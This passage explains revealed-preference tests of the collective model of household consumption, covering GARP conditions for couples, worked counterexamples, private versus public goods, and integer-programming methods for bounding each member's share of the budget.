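Two members with concave utility functions could have made the choices in a data set if and only if each observation's bundle and prices can be divided so that Ann's data (aₜ, xₜ) and Bob's data (bₜ, xₜ) each satisfy GARP.

To see why efficient choices imply this, suppose the couple maximised Uᴬ + μₜUᴮ in every observation. Then for each good they bought, in each use, Ann's marginal utility plus μₜ times Bob's equals the price times the couple's marginal utility of money. Dividing by the marginal utility of money splits the price into a part for Ann and a part for Bob, their personalised prices. (For goods they did not buy, the parts may add up to less than the price, but we can raise either part to fill the gap without affecting the argument.) Since both utility functions are concave, each member's data satisfy the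 Afriat inequalities at these prices, and therefore GARP.

In the other direction, suppose that both members' data satisfy GARP. Afriat's construction then gives each of them a utility function, with its own U's and λ's. Let Bob's weight in observation t be μₜ = λᴬₜ/λᴮₜ. Because the two lists of personalised prices add up to market prices, any division x of any bundle q satisfies

> Uᴬ(x) + μₜUᴮ(x) ≤ Uᴬₜ + μₜUᴮₜ + λᴬₜ pₜ·(q − qₜ).

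If q was affordable, the last term is zero or negative, so no affordable bundle is better than the one the couple chose. The weight μₜ can change from one observation to the next because the λ's can.

Nobody has recorded Ann's and Bob's data separately, so an economist cannot run Varian's check on each of them. For a household that buys 20 goods on eight occasions, the divisions involve 800 unknown numbers. Linear programming can handle many unknowns, but not inequalities like these, which multiply unknown prices by unknown quantities. Trying divisions one at a time can show that a record fits the model, because one successful division is enough. It cannot reject the model, because there are infinitely many divisions and all of them must fail.

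### Rules that hold for every division

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen looked for consequences of the theorem that hold however the couple divide things. Suppose Ann and Bob bought qₛ when qₜ would have cost no more. Then at least one of them must prefer xₛ to xₜ. Otherwise xₜ would have cost more than xₛ at both Ann's prices and Bob's, so qₜ would have cost more than qₛ at market prices. Total purchases do not show which of them has this preference. If qₜ would have cost more than qₛ, total purchases show nothing about either member's preference in that observation, because the prices might be divided evenly, and then neither member could have afforded xₜ.

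For each pair of bundles where someone must prefer one to the other, the economist therefore guesses that Ann does, that Bob does, or that both do. There are finitely many combinations of guesses, and a record passes if at least one combination obeys the six rules below. In these rules, "prefers" includes indifference, and each rule also applies with Ann and Bob swapped.

1. If qₜ cost no more than qₛ when the couple bought qₛ, then Ann or Bob prefers qₛ to qₜ. Otherwise both would have gained by buying qₜ.
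2. Each member's preferences carry through chains. If Ann prefers qₛ to qₜ and qₜ to qᵤ, she prefers qₛ to qᵤ. This rule comes from the consistency of each person, and efficiency plays no part in it.
3. If qₜ cost no more than qₛ when the couple bought qₛ, and Ann prefers qₜ, then Bob prefers qₛ. Otherwise a switch to qₜ would have helped Bob without hurting Ann.
4. If qₜ and qᵤ together cost no more than qₛ when the couple bought qₛ, and Ann prefers qₜ to qₛ, then Bob prefers qₛ to qᵤ. Otherwise the couple could have bought both qₜ and qᵤ, which would have helped Bob without hurting Ann.
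5. If Ann prefers qₛ to qₜ and Bob prefers qᵤ to qₜ, then qₛ and qᵤ together cost at least as much as qₜ when the couple bought qₜ. Otherwise they could have bought both and had money left over.
6. If both prefer qₛ to qₜ, then qₛ cost at least as much as qₜ when the couple bought qₜ. Otherwise they could have bought qₛ and had money left over.

Rules 4 and 5 depend on the idea that two bundles together can satisfy both people. If the couple buy both qₜ and qᵤ and use everything as before, Ann has at least what she had in observation t, and Bob has at least what he had in observation u. Anything extra harms neither of them, because neither minds what the other consumes.

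Without these two rules, every record would pass. The economist could number the observations and guess that Ann always prefers the bundle with the lower number and Bob the one with the higher. Ann and Bob would then rank every pair of bundles in opposite order, so rules 1, 2, 3 and 6 would hold automatically. *An Afriat Theorem for the Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2008) points this out in a footnote. A record can therefore fail only if, on some occasion, the household spent at least as much as two of its other bundles would have cost together.

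### Three observations that no couple could have produced

The 2005 draft contains a record that fails.

| Prices | Cost of (8, 2, 1) | Cost of (2, 1, 8) | Cost of (1, 8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | 45, bought | 20 | 23 |
| (2, 1, 5) | 23 | 45, bought | 20 |
| (1, 5, 2) | 20 | 23 | 45, bought |

Each time, the household spent 45 when its other two bundles together would have cost 43.

Suppose Ann and Bob made these choices. Each of them likes one of the three outcomes best, so at least one observation is nobody's favourite. Say it is the third, and that Ann's favourite is the first and Bob's is the second. At Ann's personalised prices in the third observation, x₁ cannot have cost less than x₃, or her data would violate GARP. In the same way, x₂ cannot have cost less than x₃ at Bob's. Adding the two inequalities gives

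> 45 = a₃·x₃ + b₃·x₃ ≤ a₃·x₁ + b₃·x₂ ≤ p₃·q₁ + p₃·q₂ = 20 + 23 = 43,

which is impossible. If both have the same favourite, the right-hand side is only 20 or 23. The table is symmetric, so the argument works whichever observation is nobody's favourite. In plain terms, the couple could have bought both favourites in the third observation, made each person at least as well off as in his or her favourite outcome, and kept 2.

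The household in this record always buys eight units of whichever good costs 5, which takes 40 of its budget of 45. When a good is cheap, the household buys only one or two units of it. Most people do roughly the opposite. A household that always spent fixed shares of its budget on the most expensive, middle and cheapest goods at these prices would fail the test only if it spent more than five-sixths of its budget on the most expensive one.

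Leaving ties aside, this is the only way a record of three observations can fail. Suppose the second bundle cost less than the other two together would have cost at the same prices. Let Ann consume everything in the first observation and Bob everything in the third, and divide the second bundle so that, at those prices, Ann's part costs less than q₁ and Bob's part costs less than q₃. Ann can then prefer q₁ to her part of the second bundle without contradiction, because she couldn't afford q₁ with her share in the second observation. The same goes for Bob and q₃. Cherchye, De Rock and Platino (2010), in *Private versus public consumption within groups*, use this construction to show that any record of three observations that fits a couple also fits a couple whose goods are all private and who don't care about each other's consumption.

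This suggests that real households will rarely fail the test, whether or not they are efficient. Two other bundles can fit together within a household's budget only if at least one costs no more than half of what the household spent. This seldom happens when a household buys much the same things from year to year. Cherchye and colleagues found in 2009 that even purchases drawn at random for Russian couples almost never failed the test.

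### Larger households

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *Supplement to "The Collective Model of Household Consumption"*, extend the theorem to M members. Each member has a list of personalised prices, the M lists add up to market prices, and each member's data must satisfy GARP. When M = 1, the only list is the market prices, so the condition is ordinary GARP.

They also show that rejecting the collective model with M members requires at least M + 1 goods and M + 1 observations.

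With only M goods, we can assume that each member cares about a different good and consumes all of it, like Ann and Bob in the two-good household of the first section. Any purchase that uses up the budget is then efficient. With only M observations, we can assume that a different member decides alone and consumes everything in each one. Each member then decides at most once, so no one can contradict an earlier choice. The same assumptions work with fewer goods or observations, with some members left out.

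The second argument also accounts for that household, whose purchases at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) are inconsistent with any single utility function. Ann may have chosen on the first occasion and Bob on the second. Likewise, any eight observations of a household are consistent with a group of eight decision makers, since each member may have chosen once.

With M + 1 goods and M + 1 observations, rejection is possible. Suppose that in every observation the household's bundle cost more than all its other bundles together. There are more observations than members, so at least one bundle is nobody's favourite. Adding the members' inequalities for that observation, as for Ann and Bob, implies that its bundle cost no more than their favourites together. If several members share a favourite, their personalised prices for it add up to no more than the market price, so it counts only once. The bundle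 therefore cost no more than all the others together, which contradicts the assumption.

For any M, some records of prices and total purchases rule out a household of M members. They can be built with M + 1 goods and M + 1 observations, with a different good expensive in each observation. For a household of five, suppose the expensive good costs 14 per unit and the other five goods cost 1 each, and the household buys 10 units of the expensive good and one of each of the others. Each bundle then costs 145 when the household buys it. At the same prices, each of the other bundles would cost 28, and all five together 140, so five members cannot have made these choices. Larger households require more extreme prices and quantities. If the expensive good costs k times as much as the others and the household buys k times as much of it, k must exceed 4 to reject a couple and about 11.3 to reject a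 household of five.

Three goods are enough to reject a couple with this method, whereas the rank condition on the Slutsky matrix needs five.

### Dictators who take turns

A record may pass the six rules and still not fit any couple, so Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen added a condition that guarantees a fit. The condition is met if the observations can be sorted into two groups that each satisfy GARP.

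Ann then decides alone and consumes everything in one group of observations, and Bob does the same in the other. Checking GARP for Ann involves only the observations in which she decides, because in the rest she consumes nothing, and spending nothing cannot reveal a preference for a bundle that costs something. The 2005 draft calls this arrangement "situation-dependent totalitarianism", and the published version calls it situation-dependent dictatorship.

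The supplement shows that the collective model allows dictatorship, in which one member gets the whole budget, even though both members must have positive weights. In the two-good household, Ann's utility could be q₁ + 2q₂ and Bob's 2q₁ + q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are each person's own consumption. At prices (1, 2), a unit of money gives Ann 1 unit of utility whichever good she buys, and gives Bob at most 2. If Ann's weight is 1 and Bob's is 0.4, the couple does best by spending everything on Ann, since 1 is more than 0.8. At prices (2, 1), a unit of money gives Bob 1 and Ann at most 2, so Bob gets everything if his weight rises above 2.

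Purchases can be consistent with two dictators even if nobody dictated. The same two purchases are also consistent with a couple in which each person wants only one good, and in that case both get something every time.

Conversely, a couple can be efficient when no pair of dictators fits. Cherchye, De Rock and Platino give this record:

| Prices | Cost of (5, 2, 2) | Cost of (2, 5, 2) | Cost of (2, 2, 5) |
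|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 24, bought | 15 | 15 |
| (1, 4, 1) | 15 | 24, bought | 15 |
| (1, 1, 4) | 15 | 15 | 24, bought |

Any two of these choices contradict each other if one person made both. If one of two people decided alone in each of the three observations, one of them must have decided at least twice, so dictatorship cannot explain the data. The choices are consistent with a couple who share, however. This works if Ann consumes everything in the first observation, Bob consumes everything in the third, and each takes half in the second. In the second observation, Ann's half cost 12 and her favourite bundle, (5, 2, 2), would have cost 15, so she could not have afforded it with her share. The same was true of Bob and (2, 2, 5).

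### Records that the rules cannot settle

Cherchye and colleagues state, without a formal proof, that any record of up to four observations that passes the six rules fits some efficient couple, whether or not it fits two dictators. Some longer records pass the rules but fit no efficient couple, which the 2005 draft proves with an example of seven goods and seven observations.

In observation t, the household buys three units of good t and one unit of every other good. The good it buys most of costs 11 in observations 1 and 7, and can cost 9.9 in observations 2 through 6. Every other good costs 1.

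| Observations | Cost of the bundle bought | Cost of any other bundle | Cost of any two others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 39 | 19 | 38 |
| 2 to 6 | 35.7 | 17.9 | 35.8 |

This record satisfies the rules if Ann prefers lower-numbered bundles and Bob prefers higher-numbered ones. Ann has her favourite bundle in observation 1, and Bob has his in observation 7. In observations 2 to 6, each of them would have preferred another bundle, but any two other bundles together would have cost 0.1 more than the couple spent.

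The theorem nevertheless rules out every couple with concave utility functions. In observation 4, Ann prefers bundle 3 and Bob prefers bundle 5, so by GARP

> 35.7 ≤ a₄·x₃ + b₄·x₅.

At market prices, bundles 3 and 5 together cost only 35.8. So bundle 3 must cost at most 0.1 less at Ann's personalised prices than at market prices, and the same holds for bundle 5 at Bob's personalised prices.

Good 1 costs 1 in observation 4. Each bundle contains at least one unit of it, so one of its three uses (Ann's consumption, Bob's consumption or public consumption) must receive at least a third of a unit. We call this the bundle's main use of good 1. Ann's price must be at least 0.7 in bundle 3's main use, because a lower price would leave more than 0.1 of the cost uncovered. By the same reasoning for Bob, Ann's price must be at most 0.3 in bundle 5's main use, so the two main uses must be different.

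The same argument in observations 2, 4 and 6 shows that bundles 1, 3, 5 and 7 each have a different main use, which is impossible because there are only three uses. The argument also works for any other guess about Ann's and Bob's preferences that satisfies the rules. Similar but less tidy examples exist with five or six observations.

The proof depends on a very narrow margin. If the expensive good cost 9 in the middle observations instead of 9.9, the limits on Ann's prices would be too loose to produce a contradiction. The example proves that some records meet one condition but not the other, though it doesn't show that such records are common among households.

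Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen expected the two conditions to converge as records get longer, because a long record will usually include a bundle that one member prefers to the couple's choice and that costs very little at the prices of the day. If Ann has such a bundle, rule 5 in effect requires that whatever Bob prefers costs almost as much as the couple spent. This is close to the condition for Bob to be the dictator in that observation. They did not prove convergence, which depends on prices and purchases varying widely, because a household that spends about the same every month will rarely have recorded a bundle that costs almost nothing.

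In their own review of the method, *Collective Household Consumption Behavior* (2010), Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen call these tests "sharp" because a record either satisfies the conditions or does not, with no allowance for wrongly recorded prices. They also acknowledge that the general model may fit couples well only because it is too permissive to reject.

A pass means that the choices are efficient for some pair of utility functions and some division of every bundle. A record that satisfies GARP always passes, since one member could have made every decision. The record of a person living alone whose tastes changed once also passes, since the test can treat the person before and after the change as two household members. A failure is much more informative, because it rules out every couple with fixed tastes who choose efficiently and don't care about each other's consumption, however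 they share and however their bargaining power varies between occasions.

### Preferences without concavity

If the utility functions are not concave, the boundary of the set of utility pairs that a couple can reach may curve inward in places. A choice on an inward-curving part can be efficient without maximising any weighted sum of the two utilities.

In 2008 Cherchye and colleagues dropped the assumptions of concavity and that neither person minds what the other consumes, requiring only that choices be Pareto efficient. So that some choices could still fail the test, they assumed that close to the sum of any two bundles there is a bundle the couple could divide so that Ann does at least as well as with one of the two, Bob does at least as well as with the other, and at least one of them does strictly better. This assumption replaces the earlier argument that extra goods do no harm.

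Under these assumptions, which do not require concave utilities, a couple could have made the choices in a record if and only if the record satisfies the 2007 rules. If utilities must be concave, the rules are necessary but not sufficient. Cherchye and colleagues condensed the rules to four and named them the collective axiom of revealed preference (CARP).

The theorem has its own version of the Afriat inequalities. For each observation t, and any bundles qᵣ and qₛ in the record, there must be positive weights α and β such that

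> αUᴬᵣ + βUᴮₛ ≤ αUᴬₜ + βUᴮₜ + pₜ·(qᵣ + qₛ − qₜ).

(If r and s are the same observation, its bundle counts only once.) The weights can differ for every combination of t, r and s, so a record that passes the rules easily satisfies the inequalities. Suppose Ann likes qᵣ at least as much as qₜ, and Bob likes qₛ at least as much as qₜ. Then by rule 5 the two bundles together cost at least as much as qₜ. If they cost more, very small weights satisfy the inequality. If they cost the same, rules 3 and 4 imply that both members are indifferent, so any weights work. Otherwise at least one of them, say Ann, ranks qᵣ below qₜ, and the inequality holds if her weight is large and Bob's is small. With concave utility functions, each observation has a single pair of weights, which has to work against every alternative.

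The seven-observation record satisfies the collective axiom of revealed preference (CARP), so an efficient couple could have made these choices, but not a couple with concave utility functions. Concavity is therefore testable for couples, although it is not for a single buyer.

Without concavity, however, we can't tell from a record whether goods are private or public. If a record fits any couple, it fits a couple who consume everything privately and each care only about themselves. It also fits a couple for whom every good is public, though one of them may then have to dislike having more of some good. Cherchye and colleagues show this with the following record.

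| Observation | Prices | Bundle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 2) | (2, 1, 0) | 12 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 9) | (0, 0, 1) | 9 |
| 3 | (2, 5, 2) | (1, 2, 0) | 12 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | 4 |

Any two of the first three choices contradict each other for a single person, so Ann and Bob must rank those three bundles in opposite orders. In observations 1 and 3 the household spent 12 when the other two bundles together cost 11, so the bundle it chose each time must be somebody's favourite of the three. If Ann ranks them 1, 2, 3, then Bob ranks them 3, 2, 1. In observation 4 the household paid 4 for (1, 1, 0) when (0, 0, 1), the second bundle, cost only 2, so Ann or Bob must prefer (1, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). If it is Ann, she must prefer (1, 1, 0) to her lowest-ranked bundle, (1, 2, 0), and if it is Bob, he must prefer it to his, (2, 1, 0). Either way, if all the goods are public, somebody prefers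 a bundle to one that contains everything in it and more. With private goods the problem disappears, because people don't have to consume what they dislike.

### Telling private goods from public ones

Chiappori and Ekeland had proved that total purchases cannot be used to tell whether goods are private or public, but only near a given set of prices. Cherchye, De Rock and Platino found that this result does not hold when all prices are considered together, even for couples with concave utility functions. They compared the general model with one in which every good is public and one in which every good is private and the members are egoistic.

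The record with costs of 24 and 15 fits a couple who consume everything privately, as the division into halves shows, but not a couple for whom every good is public. Ann and Bob must again rank the bundles in opposite orders, because any two of the choices contradict each other. Suppose both rank (2, 5, 2) in the middle, while Ann prefers (5, 2, 2) to it and Bob prefers (2, 2, 5) to it.

In the second observation the couple bought (2, 5, 2). Ann's favourite has three more units of the first good and three fewer of the second. Her choices are consistent only if her favourite cost at least as much as (2, 5, 2) at her personalised prices, so her price for the second good cannot exceed her price for the first. Her price for the first good was at most its market price of 1, so she was willing to pay at most 1 for the second. By the same reasoning about the third good, Bob was also willing to pay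 at most 1 for the second. Together they would have paid at most 2 a unit for a good that cost 4, so an efficient couple would have bought less of it.

Another record fits a couple with only public goods but not one with only private goods. It has four goods and four observations. In each observation, the household buys one unit of a different good at a price of 7, while the other three goods cost 4 each. Any two of the other bundles would together cost 8, more than the 7 spent, so the record passes the rules.

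Suppose all the goods are private. Any two choices would again be inconsistent if one person had made both, so Ann and Bob rank the observations in opposite orders. Say that Ann ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst. Let her get a fraction α of the unit bought in observation 2 and a fraction β of the unit bought in observation 3, while Bob gets the rest.

- In observation 2, Ann prefers what she got in observation 1, so it must have cost at least as much as her share. At most it was a whole unit, which would have cost 4, so 7α ≤ 4.
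- In observation 3, Ann prefers what she got in observation 2, so 7β ≤ 4α.
- In observation 3, Bob prefers what he got in observation 4, so 7(1 − β) ≤ 4, which makes β at least 3/7.

The last two conditions imply that 4α is at least 3, so α is at least 3/4. But the first condition makes α at most 4/7.

If the goods are public, the couple can divide the prices rather than the quantities, and the division can differ between observations. Cherchye, De Rock and Platino give personalised prices at which both members' choices satisfy GARP.

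They used four goods to keep the example simple and say that similar ones exist with three. Rejecting the private-goods model without also rejecting the general one takes at least four observations, because any three that fit the general model for a couple also fit the private-goods model. With three goods and four observations, it is therefore possible to distinguish all three models from total purchases. A household may also have both private and public goods, so purchases that fit neither the all-private nor the all-public model may still fit a mixed one.

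Assuming in advance whether each good is private or public also makes testing easier. If all goods are public, each person consumes the whole bundle, so the economist knows the personalised quantities and only the division of prices is unknown. If all goods are private and the members are egoistic, each member pays the market price for what they consume, and only the division of quantities is unknown. In both cases the GARP comparisons no longer multiply one unknown by another, so a computer can feasibly check them.

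## Computing the test and recovering each member's share (2008–2018)

The six rules for couples leave a finite number of cases to check, but that number quickly becomes too large as observations are added. Each comparison between two bundles allows three guesses (Ann, Bob or both), and a record of T observations contains up to T² comparisons, so there can be as many as 3 to the power T² cases. A household observed eight times has 56 comparisons between different bundles, which makes about 5 × 10²⁶ cases, and a computer checking a billion cases per second would need more than 16 billion years to get through them.

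### Leaving out observations that cannot matter

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2008), in *Nonparametric tests of collectively rational consumption behavior*, describe two ways to shrink the problem, both starting with an ordinary GARP test. Filtering drops every observation that is not involved in any GARP violation. Subsetting sorts the remaining observations into groups that do not affect each other and tests each group separately, and the record passes if every group passes.

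Neither step changes the test's result. To show this, we put two observations in the same group whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from each to the other. Chains between groups run only one way, which lets us rank the groups so that no bundle in a lower group is revealed preferred to one in a higher group. Suppose every group passes the test on its own, and that Ann and Bob both prefer any bundle in a higher group to any bundle in a lower one.

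The whole record then obeys the rules. Rules 1 and 2 hold because a bundle the couple could have afforded is never in a higher group than the one they bought, and because a ranking is transitive. Rules 3 to 6 can fail only if Ann or Bob prefers an affordable bundle to the one the couple bought. That bundle cannot be in a higher group, because it was affordable, or in a lower one, because Ann or Bob prefers it, so it must be in the same group, where the rules already hold. Filtering drops only observations in groups that satisfy GARP, and such groups always pass. Conversely, if any group fails, the whole record fails.

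Cherchye and colleagues tried both steps on the purchases of 148 Russian couples, each seen eight times. To get longer records, they pooled couples whose husbands were born in the same year and treated each pool as one couple with fixed tastes. This gave 42 records of 8 to 128 observations. Nineteen of the records satisfied GARP and needed no further test. Filtering reduced the average record from 28 observations to 13, and the largest group in each record averaged 9. The longest record shrank much less, from 128 observations to 110, and 101 of those were in a single group.

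### The rules as an integer programme

For the groups that remain, a computer can search for a set of preferences that obeys the rules. Let zᴬₛₜ be 1 if Ann prefers qₛ to qₜ and 0 if not, and define zᴮₛₜ in the same way for Bob. These indicators are the unknowns. The prices and purchases supply the constants:

- c(s, t) is 1 if the couple could have afforded qₜ when they bought qₛ, and 0 if not.
- c(s, t+u) is 1 if they could have afforded qₜ and qᵤ together, and 0 if not.
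- c⁺ is the same as c, except that the couple must also have had money left over.

Each rule then becomes a linear inequality, which must hold for all observations and also with Ann and Bob swapped.

| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 1. Somebody prefers the bundle they bought | zᴬₛₜ + zᴮₛₜ ≥ c(s, t) |
| 2. Preferences carry through chains | zᴬₛᵤ + zᴬᵤₜ ≤ 1 + zᴬₛₜ |
| 3. If Ann prefers an affordable bundle, Bob prefers the one they bought | c(s, t) + zᴬₜₛ ≤ 1 + zᴮₛₜ |
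| 4. The same, when they could have afforded two bundles together | c(s, t+u) + zᴬₜₛ ≤ 1 + zᴮₛᵤ |
| 5. They could not have bought a bundle that Ann prefers and one that Bob prefers, with money left over | zᴬₛₜ + zᴮᵤₜ ≤ 2 − c⁺(t, s+u) |
| 6. They could not have bought a bundle that both prefer, with money left over | zᴬₛₜ + zᴮₛₜ ≤ 2 − c⁺(t, s) |

In the third row, if both terms on the left are 1, the right-hand side must be at least 2, so Bob's indicator must be 1. If either term is 0, the constraint holds whether Bob's indicator is 0 or 1. The other constraints work similarly. For the three-observation record that no couple could have produced, the programme has twelve indicators and so 4,096 possible settings, each of which violates at least one constraint.

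A solver first lets the indicators take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme. If that has no solution, neither does the original. If the solution includes fractional indicators, the solver picks one, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process for each case. Whenever the linear programme has no solution, the solver can discard every setting that shares the values fixed so far, so it does not have to check the settings one by one.

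On a desktop computer of the time, this took less than five minutes for each record except the longest, which exceeded the computer's memory. That record had a group of 101 observations, for which rule 2 alone requires about two million constraints. Cherchye and colleagues instead drew 100 random samples of 50 observations from that group, 100 of 60 and 100 of 70. All the samples passed, as did the other 41 records. If any sample fails, the whole record fails. But unlike filtering, sampling can change the result, because a record can fail even if every sample from it passes.

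### Dividing the purchases

For couples with concave utility functions, the integer programme checks only a necessary condition. An exact test is possible when all goods are private and the members are egoistic. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2008) wrote this test as a mixed-integer programme, in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1 and the rest can vary continuously. The *Review of Economic Studies* published a revised version of their working paper, *The Revealed Preference Approach to Collective Consumption Behavior*, in 2011.

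For each observation t, the unknowns are the nonnegative quantities qᴬₜ and qᴮₜ that Ann and Bob consume and the amounts yᴬₜ and yᴮₜ that they spend. The budget yₜ is known. The indicator zᴬₛₜ is 1 if Ann prefers what she got in observation s to what she got in observation t. The constraints below are for Ann, and Bob's are the same.

1. **qᴬₜ + qᴮₜ = qₜ.** What the two of them consume adds up to what the household bought.
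2. **qᴬₜ ≥ kᴬₜ.** Here kᴬₜ lists the quantities that the economist knows Ann consumed. It is zero for goods about which the economist knows nothing.
3. **yᴬₜ = pₜ·qᴬₜ.** Ann's spending is the cost of her part at market prices. This is her share of the budget.
4. **yᴬₛ − pₛ·qᴬₜ < Mₛzᴬₛₜ.** This compares budgets. If Ann could have afforded her part of bundle t with her share in observation s, the left-hand side is zero or positive, so the indicator has to be 1. Mₛ is a number larger than the household's budget, which makes the constraint harmless once the indicator is 1.
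5. **zᴬₛᵤ + zᴬᵤₜ ≤ 1 + zᴬₛₜ.** Ann's preferences carry through chains.
6. **yᴬₜ − pₜ·qᴬₛ ≤ yₜ(1 − zᴬₛₜ).** This is GARP. If Ann prefers her part of bundle s, the right-hand side is zero, so that part cannot have been cheaper than what she bought in observation t. If the indicator is 0, the constraint says only that she spent no more than the whole budget.

The working paper set Mₛ equal to the budget, which unintentionally excludes a couple in which Ann gets the whole budget on one occasion and nothing on another. *Revealed preference tests of collectively rational consumption behavior* (Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues, 2015) solves this by requiring Mₛ to be strictly greater than the budget.

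Every constraint is linear, and the programme has a solution exactly when some egoistic couple with concave utility functions could have made the purchases. If all goods are public, personalised prices replace the divided quantities, and the rest of the programme keeps its form. The programme also works for households with both private and public goods, as long as the economist knows which are which and no good is partly both. Engineers later adapted it to look for coordination between radars.

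### Knowing who consumed what

Constraint 2 adds information about individuals. An assignable quantity is consumption that the economist can attribute to one member, such as a woman's coat or a man's hours of leisure. The programme uses this quantity as a lower bound on that member's consumption and assumes that the other member doesn't care about it.

The two-good household from the first section shows how much this information can add. It bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). If a survey shows only that Ann and Bob each consumed two of the four units of the good they bought more of each time, the data still fit an egoistic couple. Ann may have consumed (0, 2) and then (2, 2), and Bob (2, 2) and then (2, 0), with neither of them contradicting an earlier choice. But if the survey also shows that they split the other good equally, each consumed (1, 2) and then (2, 1).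 Each paid 5 the first time when (2, 1) would have cost 4, and 5 the second time when (1, 2) would have cost 4. Both violate GARP, so no egoistic couple fits the data. Two observations are enough here, whereas a test that uses only total purchases needs at least three to reject a couple.

Cherchye and colleagues suggest another source of such information. If a wife's tastes stay the same after her husband dies, everything she buys as a widow is assignable to her, and the economist can add those purchases to the couple's record. The programme then also tests this assumption.

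### Why long records are hard

A computer can quickly check a proposed division of the purchases by running a GARP test for each member. Finding a division that passes is much harder. Talla Nobibon and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, even without assignable quantities. A method guaranteed to solve it quickly could also be used to solve quickly every other problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Talla Nobibon and Frits Spieksma had already proved in 2010 that testing the collective axiom of revealed preference (CARP) is NP-complete, and Rahul Deb proved the same for situation-dependent dictatorship in 2011.

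The case of two dictators shows why the test is hard to compute. Suppose we colour each observation red if Ann decided and blue if Bob did. The record fits two dictators if some colouring leaves no GARP violation all in one colour. This would be easy to check if violations involved only two observations. We could colour one observation red, everything that contradicts it blue, everything that contradicts those red, and so on, until we had either coloured the whole record or found a conflict. But when a violation involves three observations, colouring one of them red does not determine the colours of the other two, so the computer has to try different possibilities. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, in *The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference for Collective Households*, studied how hard the tests are to compute when they use only pairs of observations.

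NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as records get longer, so it is no obstacle for a household observed eight times. It matters when economists pool many households or use supermarket scanner data, which can record many purchases.

One response is to write a smaller programme. Talla Nobibon and colleagues replaced the constraints on chains by giving each member a number uₜ between 0 and 1 for every observation, with

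> uₛ − uₜ < zₛₜ and zₛₜ − 1 ≤ uₛ − uₜ.

These constraints make the indicator 1 exactly when uₛ is at least as large as uₜ. Since numbers are always in a consistent order, the programme no longer needs a separate constraint for every three observations. For a couple observed 100 times, this cuts the number of constraints from 1.9 million to about 40,000. The researchers consider such exact methods useful for records of up to 100 to 150 observations.

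For longer records they use simulated annealing, a form of guided trial and error. The computer starts with some division of the purchases and counts the comparisons that help to violate GARP for Ann or for Bob. It then keeps changing the division, accepting any change that lowers the count and sometimes one that raises it, so that it is less likely to get stuck at a division that no small change improves. If the count reaches zero, the record passes. If it doesn't, the result is undecided, because there might be a suitable division that the computer never tried. The method can therefore never reject the collective model, which is a serious limitation because the test's failures are more informative than its passes. Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and De Rock (2011), in *Heuristics for Deciding Collectively Rational Consumption Behavior*, had earlier used methods based on colouring graphs for CARP.

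### From a test to bounds on each share

Every solution of the mixed-integer programme is one way the couple could have divided their budget. Minimising yᴬₜ under the programme's constraints gives the smallest share Ann could have had in observation t, and maximising it under the same constraints gives the largest. Bob's bounds follow by subtraction.

Cherchye and colleagues give an example with three goods, to which the following numbers belong.

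| Prices | Cost of (1, 0, 0) | Cost of (0, 1, 0) | Cost of (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (110, 100, 5) | 110, bought | 100 | 5 |
| (100, 110, 5) | 100 | 110, bought | 5 |
| (55, 55, 100) | 55 | 55 | 100, bought |

Any two of these choices would be inconsistent if one person had made them, so Ann and Bob must rank the three observations in opposite orders. In each of the first two observations, the couple spent 110 when the other two bundles together would have cost 105, so each of these two must be either Ann's or Bob's favourite. Suppose the first is Ann's and the second is Bob's.

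Ann prefers what she got in the first observation to what she got in the third. Her choices are consistent only if, at the third observation's prices, what she got in the first would have cost at least as much as her share of the budget. The household's whole first bundle would have cost only 55 at those prices, so her share was at most 55. The same reasoning applied to Bob and the second bundle, which would also have cost 55, limits his share to 55. They had 100 to spend between them, so each share was between 45 and 55.

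In the first observation, Bob would rather have had what he got in the third, so he must not have been able to afford it. He got at most 55% of the household's third bundle, which cost 5 at the first prices, so his share of the first budget was at most 2.75 and Ann's was at least 107.25. Three purchases are therefore enough to work out almost exactly how the couple divided their money, although nobody observed who consumed what.

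However, we cannot tell from the record which of them is Ann, because the programme treats the two members alike and any solution remains a solution if we swap their names. Without further information, the solver would report only that Ann's share in the first observation lies between 0 and 110, even though it cannot be between 2.75 and 107.25. For the same reason, bounds from total purchases alone are always centred on an equal split, however unequal the true one was. A single fact can be enough to remove the ambiguity. For example, if we know that Ann consumed more than half of the first good in the first observation, her share lies between 107.25 and 110.

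An economist can also add an assumption and check whether any solution remains. In this record, for example, no solution gives each member at least a tenth of the budget every time.

These bounds apply to the level of each member's share, which Chiappori's 1992 method determines only up to an unknown additive constant. The revealed-preference method can limit that constant because it compares situations that are far apart. If a person's share were 10 higher in every situation, they might be able to afford a bundle that would make their choices inconsistent.

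### Bounds for real couples

The example works because the price of the third good rises from 5 to 100. Real prices seldom vary that much, and few surveys follow a household for long. In *Sharing Rule Identification for General Collective Consumption Models* (2012), Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues therefore used an estimated demand function to predict choices in situations that the survey did not record.

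Suppose a couple buy the bundle q. The computer looks for two hypothetical situations. In the first, they would buy q₁ when they could afford q and q₂ together. In the second, they would buy q₂ when they could afford q and q₁ together. If both exist, one member must prefer q₁ to q, and the other must prefer q₂ to q.

To see why, suppose that only Ann could have afforded q in the first situation. The couple could afford q and q₂ together, and Bob's share would not cover q, so Ann's share was enough to buy q₂. She therefore prefers q₁ to q₂. If she were also the only one who could have afforded q in the second situation, she would prefer q₂ to q₁ by the same argument, which is a contradiction.

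So one member's actual share is less than the cost of q₁ at the actual prices, and the other's is less than the cost of q₂. The computer searches for the two situations that minimize the sum of these costs. In the example above, the third observation is the actual situation, the other two are the hypothetical ones, and each cost is 55. If the sum is no larger than the budget, no division is possible, and the model fails. The method uses only pairs of bundles, not longer chains, so the true bounds may be tighter.

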